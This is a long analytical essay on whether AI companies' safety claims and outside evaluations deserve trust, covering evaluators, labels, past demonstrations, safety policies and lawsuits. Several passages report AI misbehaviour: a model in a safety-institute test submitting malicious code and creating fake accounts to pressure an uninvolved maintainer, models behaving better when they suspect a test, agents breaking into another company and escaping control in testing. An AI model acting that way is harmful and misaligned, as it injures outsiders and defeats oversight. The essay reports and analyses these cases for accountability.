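| Evaluator | Chance it reports low risk when the risk is low | Chance it reports low risk when the risk is high | Belief in low risk after a reassuring report | Belief in low risk after a critical report |
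|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Reluctant to offend | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |

A reassuring report from the reluctant evaluator raises the listener's confidence only from 50% to 58%. A critical report lowers it almost as much as one from the independent evaluator would, because even a timid evaluator rarely criticizes without reason. So someone who agrees with Gyges should still take METR's criticisms seriously, but give less weight to its agreement that the risks were low.

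The finding that progress has doubled is harder to classify. It went further than Anthropic's public statements, and it supports those who want AI development to slow down. It would also impress investors, and it came out in the same month that Anthropic's shares began trading. METR had no stake in the share price, but a skeptic who thinks that warnings work as advertising could reasonably count this finding as another example.

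Other people wanted more evidence rather than a different evaluator. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation but wished the company had redacted less. Mowshowitz also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A congressional committee could read the redacted parts without publishing them, although its members would need help to understand them.

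Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). A financial auditor checks accounts against agreed rules, but AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also have learned in training to do well on the tests. Without agreed methods, the public has to rely on the evaluator's judgment, which is sensible only if the public can see the evidence. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that nobody can compare results from evaluators who use different methods, and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights.

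### When the test itself goes wrong

A government body can speak more bluntly. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which Britain's AI Security Institute released in October 2026, describes a test the institute ran in July on Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It says no harm resulted.

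The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often described the scenario as a test, so some of the improvement may appear only when they think they are being tested.

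Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company could have blamed only the institute for running a hacking test with a live internet connection. People who read both reports had good reason to trust the model less. They might also have trusted Anthropic a little more for accepting an unpleasant finding, and perhaps the institute too, for publishing an account of its own accident. A poll that asked only about "trust in AI" would have combined these reactions.

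The institute does not need Anthropic's money or goodwill to keep operating, which makes its reports easier to believe than a company's own. But it needs developers' cooperation to test a model with the safeguards off. It also had its own reputation to protect in this case, since its setup had failed to keep the model away from a stranger.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on people inside the company to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

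The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from openly disagreeing about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. OpenAI did not cut off its evaluators. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found new vulnerabilities. METR published the results on October 22.

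The effect on other employees may matter more than who was right in this case. Even if the company's account is entirely accurate, an OpenAI employee who notices a problem now has to wonder how much she can safely tell an evaluator. Evaluators would then hear less and might report fewer problems, which the public could mistake for an improvement. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators and letting someone outside the company review disputes about them.

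### Labels

Few people will read a METR report, but a certification label, like the safety mark on a toaster, lets shoppers see an outsider's judgment at a glance. Researchers have tested whether such labels would make people trust AI.

Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302 about hypothetical high-stakes and low-stakes uses of AI. A certification label increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it in both cases, with a larger effect when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data handling, but doubted that it could show how well the system would perform.

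Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in the online experiment they report in *In Seal We Trust?*. Seals generally did not change how much people trusted an AI system. People most wanted seals that promised verification, but they understood those seals the least. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution issuing the seal. In polls, 43% of Americans trust independent experts and 15% trust AI companies, so a seal from a university might well raise trust more than one from an association of developers, though nobody seems to have tested this with real institutions and real AI products.

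We can't tell from either study whether the extra trust was warranted, because participants were reacting to a label on a description, with no actual system behind it. They would have trusted a worthless label just as much if it looked the same.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman (2011) checked websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier. They were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, so visitors who felt safer on seeing the seal were mistaken. TRUSTe's requirements were loose, and dubious sites had more reason than famous ones to want a seal. Sites with a competing seal, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than sites without it. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the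 annual checks it promised.

The same thing could happen with AI if the companies that most need to reassure people are the first to buy certification and the certifier they pay is not strict. A safety label for AI also goes out of date faster than one for a toaster, because developers update their models every few months. A model that passed in spring may have been replaced by summer under the same product name.

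### Markets where buyers cannot see quality

Having no labels also does harm. Suppose half of the AI tools for some job are good and worth $100 to a buyer, and the rest are bad and worth $40. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay no more than the average, $70. If a good tool costs $80 to provide, its makers lose money at $70 and stop selling it. Only bad tools remain, and buyers who realize this will pay only $40. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars.

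Alexander Erlei and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with a simulated market of this kind in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*. They varied the share of low-quality AI systems and how much sellers had to disclose, then compared people's choices with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Hidden quality discouraged people from using AI systems, including ones that would have helped them. Even partial disclosure improved their decisions.

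This experiment comes closer to measuring warranted trust than the label studies do, because some of the systems were worse than others and people could choose well or badly. But the experimenters guaranteed that the disclosures were true. In a real market, someone has to check them, and buyers have to believe whoever does.

A label can therefore raise warranted trust if bad products usually fail to get it and products that deteriorate lose it. In the lemons example, a certifier that passed every good tool and no bad ones would let the good makers charge up to $100 and stay in business. If it passed every tool, buyers would know no more than before, and those who believed the label would pay up to $100 for something worth $40. The certifier needs the right to retest without warning and to withdraw the label publicly, and it needs income that does not depend on how many products pass. A false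 label should also cost the developer money, and lawsuits over safety claims may eventually have that effect. Under its current arrangement, METR has independent income but cannot insist on access, so a label based on that arrangement would be only as good as the evidence Anthropic chose to show.

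## Have AI companies' demonstrations and safety claims held up?

People deciding whether to believe an AI company can look at how the industry's earlier claims turned out. Some are now old enough to check, including those made in two 2023 showcases, one by Google and one by the driverless taxi company Cruise.

### Google's Gemini video

On December 6, 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which the model seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw. As the person turned a squiggly line into a drawing of a duck, the model described each stage and offered facts about ducks. It also interpreted gestures and identified a sleight-of-hand trick.

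Bloomberg soon reported that Google had given the model still images from the footage and typed prompts, not live video or speech. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, nevertheless told a conference that the video was "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She meant that the prompts and answers were genuine and that Google had only shortened parts of the video.

The law firm Kelley Drye noted that Google had disclosed the shortening in a caption at the start of the video, and had disclosed in text under the "more" button that it reduced the delay before each answer. But viewers had to find a separate blog post to learn about the still images and typed prompts.

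After the criticism, Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, posted another video. The Decoder (2023) concluded from it that Gemini had the skills underlying the demonstration but could not combine live video analysis with speech. That missing ability would matter a great deal to a blind person hoping the model could guide her across a room.

The Gemini video advertised ability, not safety, but a company could make an equally misleading film of its chatbot refusing dangerous requests.

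In September 2024, Google agreed to unlist the video after an inquiry by an advertising watchdog (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video*, 2024). People can still watch it alongside the blog post. The watchdog did not rule on whether the video was misleading. Google later released an assistant that does talk about live video, so the showcase was a fair forecast, though it poorly described what Google had in December 2023.

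### Cruise and the terrible drivers

In July 2023 Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times and several local papers with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". According to *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism* (Dnistran, 2023), Cruise said in the advertisement that 42,795 Americans had died in car crashes the year before, and that its taxis never drove drunk, drowsy or distracted.

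All of this could be true without Cruise's cars being any safer than human drivers. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the figure in the advertisement works out at roughly one death per 75 million miles. Cruise's driverless cars had covered only a few million miles. If they were exactly as deadly as human drivers, their chance of completing *m* million miles without a death would be

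P(no deaths) = e^(−m/75).

If Cruise's cars had been only as safe as human drivers, they would still have had a 96% chance of driving 3 million miles without a death, so a record with no deaths would have been almost no evidence that they were safer. Cruise would have needed about 225 million miles without a death to bring that chance down to 5%. Minor crashes are much more common, so they would have allowed a useful comparison sooner.

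In August a state commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. That month a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the company's fleet was soon halved. On October 2 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her, as Fortune (2023) reported, and then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. A sober, attentive human driver might well have hit her too, but would probably have checked where she was before moving again.

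California officials accused Cruise of leaving out key facts about the crash, according to Fortune (2023), and the state took away its driverless permit. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. It then took all its driverless cars off the road, saying its priority was to "rebuild public trust", and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. A year later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report about the crash. General Motors soon gave up on robotaxis, after spending $10 billion on them, according to The Autopian.

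Cruise would probably have lost its permit even if it had never run an advertisement about human drivers, because the state objected to the crash and to how Cruise reported it. But the crash and the false report gave the public good reason to have less trust in the cars' competence and the company's honesty.

ETA's *Humans make terrible drivers* describes growing skepticism of the whole self-driving industry, even as its supporters tried to distinguish Cruise from more careful companies. Passengers had some reason to wonder whether other companies' software could make a mistake like Cruise's, but Cruise's false report was much weaker evidence about other companies.

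### The promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models before release, to protect the models' weights from theft, and to report what the models could and could not do, but nobody had the job of checking that they did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had done each one. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed 75.6% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

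The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 items (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed much later than the others. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (One passage gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the companies' individual scores.)

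A company with a zero may still have protected its weights, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish anything. They also have a better excuse for saying little about security than about any other subject, since a detailed description of their security measures could help a thief. But for each of the three security items, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

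The scores can also be too generous. Labeling AI-made sound and images had the highest average, 92.2%, but many companies earned full marks only because they made no models that produce either. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

The 53% measures how much evidence the companies gave the public, and it is a poor guide to how safely they behaved. OpenAI had the best score, yet in July 2026 its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A skeptic can fairly say that the companies invited public credit for these promises and then often failed to show that they had kept them.

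### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to having stricter safeguards in place before a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not provide those safeguards in time.

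On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a third version that dropped the promise. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" and blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but the tests turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question either. Anthropic also said governments had done less than it had hoped.

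Finally, some of the safeguards Anthropic would eventually need might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said this would have defeated the purpose.

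The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a public list of safety goals, which the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a risk report every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by early July.

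Heidy Khlaaf, who had also criticized the Mythos announcement, thought the change was aimed at customers. In comments republished by the AI Now Institute, she said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests and showing that it was "open for business". She also thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now.

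In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some of them had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

Anthropic can fairly reply that it always said the policy would change as it learned more. But people value a company's promise to pause mainly because they expect the company to keep it even when pausing would hurt its business, and competition is what makes pausing hurt. If Anthropic had meant that it would pause only if its competitors did the same, it could have written that in 2023. Its reasons for the change may be good, and it announced the change openly, unlike Cruise with its crash report. The episode therefore casts more doubt on the reliability of Anthropic's promises than on its honesty.

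Khlaaf's explanation fits less well with Anthropic's later decisions. Within two months, the company limited access to Mythos Preview, and in November it delayed training its next model. A company that had stopped caring about safety would have had little reason to do either. But the new policy does not appear to have required either step, so the public could not have held Anthropic to them if it had decided otherwise.

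The risk reports have already been somewhat useful. In May, METR published a criticism of the company's reasoning that it could not have made without the first report.

### The Mythos warning eight months later

Critics suspected that Anthropic's April warning about Mythos Preview was advertising. Two later pieces of evidence, one about the model and one about its rivals, help test that suspicion.

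*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, described an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. HAWK is a method of signing digital messages, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate to become an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits makes an attack far more than twice as easy. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

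HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme the day after Anthropic announced this result, according to PostQuantum.com. They had a strong incentive to look for a mistake in the attack, so their withdrawal is much better evidence for the result than Anthropic's announcement of its own work, which alone would normally be a reason for caution.

The result supports the claim that Mythos Preview has rare technical ability. It supports the claim about software flaws only indirectly, because finding a weakness in a mathematical design differs from finding a programmer's mistake in a web browser. It is also unclear how much credit belongs to the researcher. HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack put no one's messages at risk.

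The evidence about rivals comes from the AI Security Institute. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of the institute's simulated company networks, a small and weakly defended one. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened this network and had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in.

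This result bears out Anthropic's prediction that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities. The test used newer models from another company, so it did not measure Mythos Preview itself. The institute also turned off the models' safeguards and had nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

The attack on Hugging Face in July is evidence from outside the laboratory that OpenAI's agents can break into a real company, and that the company's staff can notice and respond. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents working together. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face's staff.

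| What Anthropic claimed in April | Later evidence | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is better than nearly all humans at finding and exploiting software flaws | The HAWK attack and the institute's April tests | Rare ability is well supported, but a direct comparison with human experts is missing |
| Other developers would soon have similar models | OpenAI's models in July and December | Well supported |
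| Defenders needed a head start | Rivals caught up within months | Plausible, but nobody knows how many attacks the head start prevented |
| Anthropic lacked safeguards good enough for general release | None from outside the company | Unchecked |

Only the claims in the last two rows would justify withholding the model. Checking the third would require estimating how many flaws criminals would have exploited if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Outsiders could have tested the fourth more easily by attacking the safeguards Anthropic had at the time, much as they did in its public challenge in 2025. Without such a test, people who believe the warning about the model's abilities still have to take the company's word that a general release would have been unsafe.

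The most important factual claims in Anthropic's announcement have held up, contrary to any dismissal of the whole announcement as hype. This is a better outcome for the company than its critics expected.

### Lawsuits over reassurance

AI companies' safety claims now also face legal challenges. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings.

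Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, strengthened delusions and encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. They also say that OpenAI misled people into thinking it had tested the product adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want the courts to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values.

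OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It added that no system can be perfect and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The incidents in the lawsuits may all date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current product is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

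"Industry-leading" is a weak safety claim, because a company could have the best protections in its industry and still have poor ones. It would be more useful to know how often the protections fail when a teenager in distress uses the product.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has also begun an inquiry. In October it sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents and safeguards. The commission also wanted the companies' marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), presumably to compare what they advertised with what happened. It has not accused either company of breaking the law. Later that month, Axios reported that Anthropic had said the inquiry could bring significant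 costs and changes to its models' design.

Lawyers disagree about which claims can get a company into trouble. The law firm Benesch, which reviews the Federal Trade Commission's recent cases in *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025), advises companies to have evidence for everything they say or imply about AI in their marketing. But Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, told the commission that it cannot base a deception case on what AI companies say about their products' accuracy and fairness.

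If the law punishes only claims that someone can prove false, companies have a reason to be vague. A claim like "our filters stop 95% of these attacks" would help the public, but it is easy to test and therefore riskier to make than "we take safety seriously," which is very hard to disprove. A rule meant to protect people from misleading claims could therefore leave them with less useful information, unless courts also consider what vague claims imply.

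### Lawsuits over warnings

On November 12 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They argue that the work breaks California's law against unfair competition, and that pursuing self-improving AI or superintelligence is unlawful in itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

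Part of their evidence comes from the companies' own statements about their technology. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) gives examples of frank statements by industry leaders. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

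The companies did not immediately respond to Swenson's requests for comment, and no court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported. The leaders' warnings show that they expected serious danger, but a judge would still have to decide whether anything the companies are doing now is unlawful.

Four days later California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, citing both the company's warnings and its reassurances. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and therefore knew about the danger and could have foreseen the attack. The complaint also says that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly claiming that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, which hid how poorly prepared it was.

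OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). He said the company took the problem seriously and had worked constructively with the attorney general's office. The state disputes this and says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

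The state's complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures would be a rate of 8% in 1,000 tests, but 0.0008% in 10 million. The failures may also have ranged from a brief visit to a forbidden website to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which would be serious even if every other test went well.

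### What a company can still say

An AI company can be accused of deception if it reassures people and something then goes wrong, but if it warns them, it gives its opponents evidence that it knew of the danger. Not mentioning safety, which was the airlines' old policy and which a company's lawyers might recommend, is also risky. In its case against OpenAI, Florida alleges, among other things, that the company concealed risks.

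Drug makers face the same difficulty and still print long lists of side effects. The lists often help them in court, because a patient who has read one can decide whether to take the drug. AI companies can use the same defense for some risks to their customers, but it is much weaker for risks to outsiders such as Hugging Face. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, so no warning could have excused OpenAI from containing its agents.

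The lawsuits mostly allege that a company's actions did not match its statements. California alleges that OpenAI knew the danger of cyberattacks but tested its models without enough protection, while telling people that the protection was there. The state does not object to OpenAI's having warned about cyberattacks. Such a warning is much less damaging to a company that can show it acted on it.

Precise statements would also help. Suppose a developer announced that it had run 4,000 tests in the spring with its model's safeguards off, that the model had escaped its test environment three times, and that staff had noticed within an hour each time. This would be less comforting than a promise of strict control and constant oversight, but an outside evaluator with access to the company's records could check the figures, and if they were accurate, it would be hard to call them deceptive.

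The first company to publish such numbers would look worse than rivals that publish nothing. Readers might take three escapes as a sign of carelessness, when the other companies may have had 30 or may not have been counting. A law that makes every developer report its failures removes this disadvantage. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require it within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws will help the public judge the companies only if officials publish enough of what they receive, including how many tests the incidents came from.
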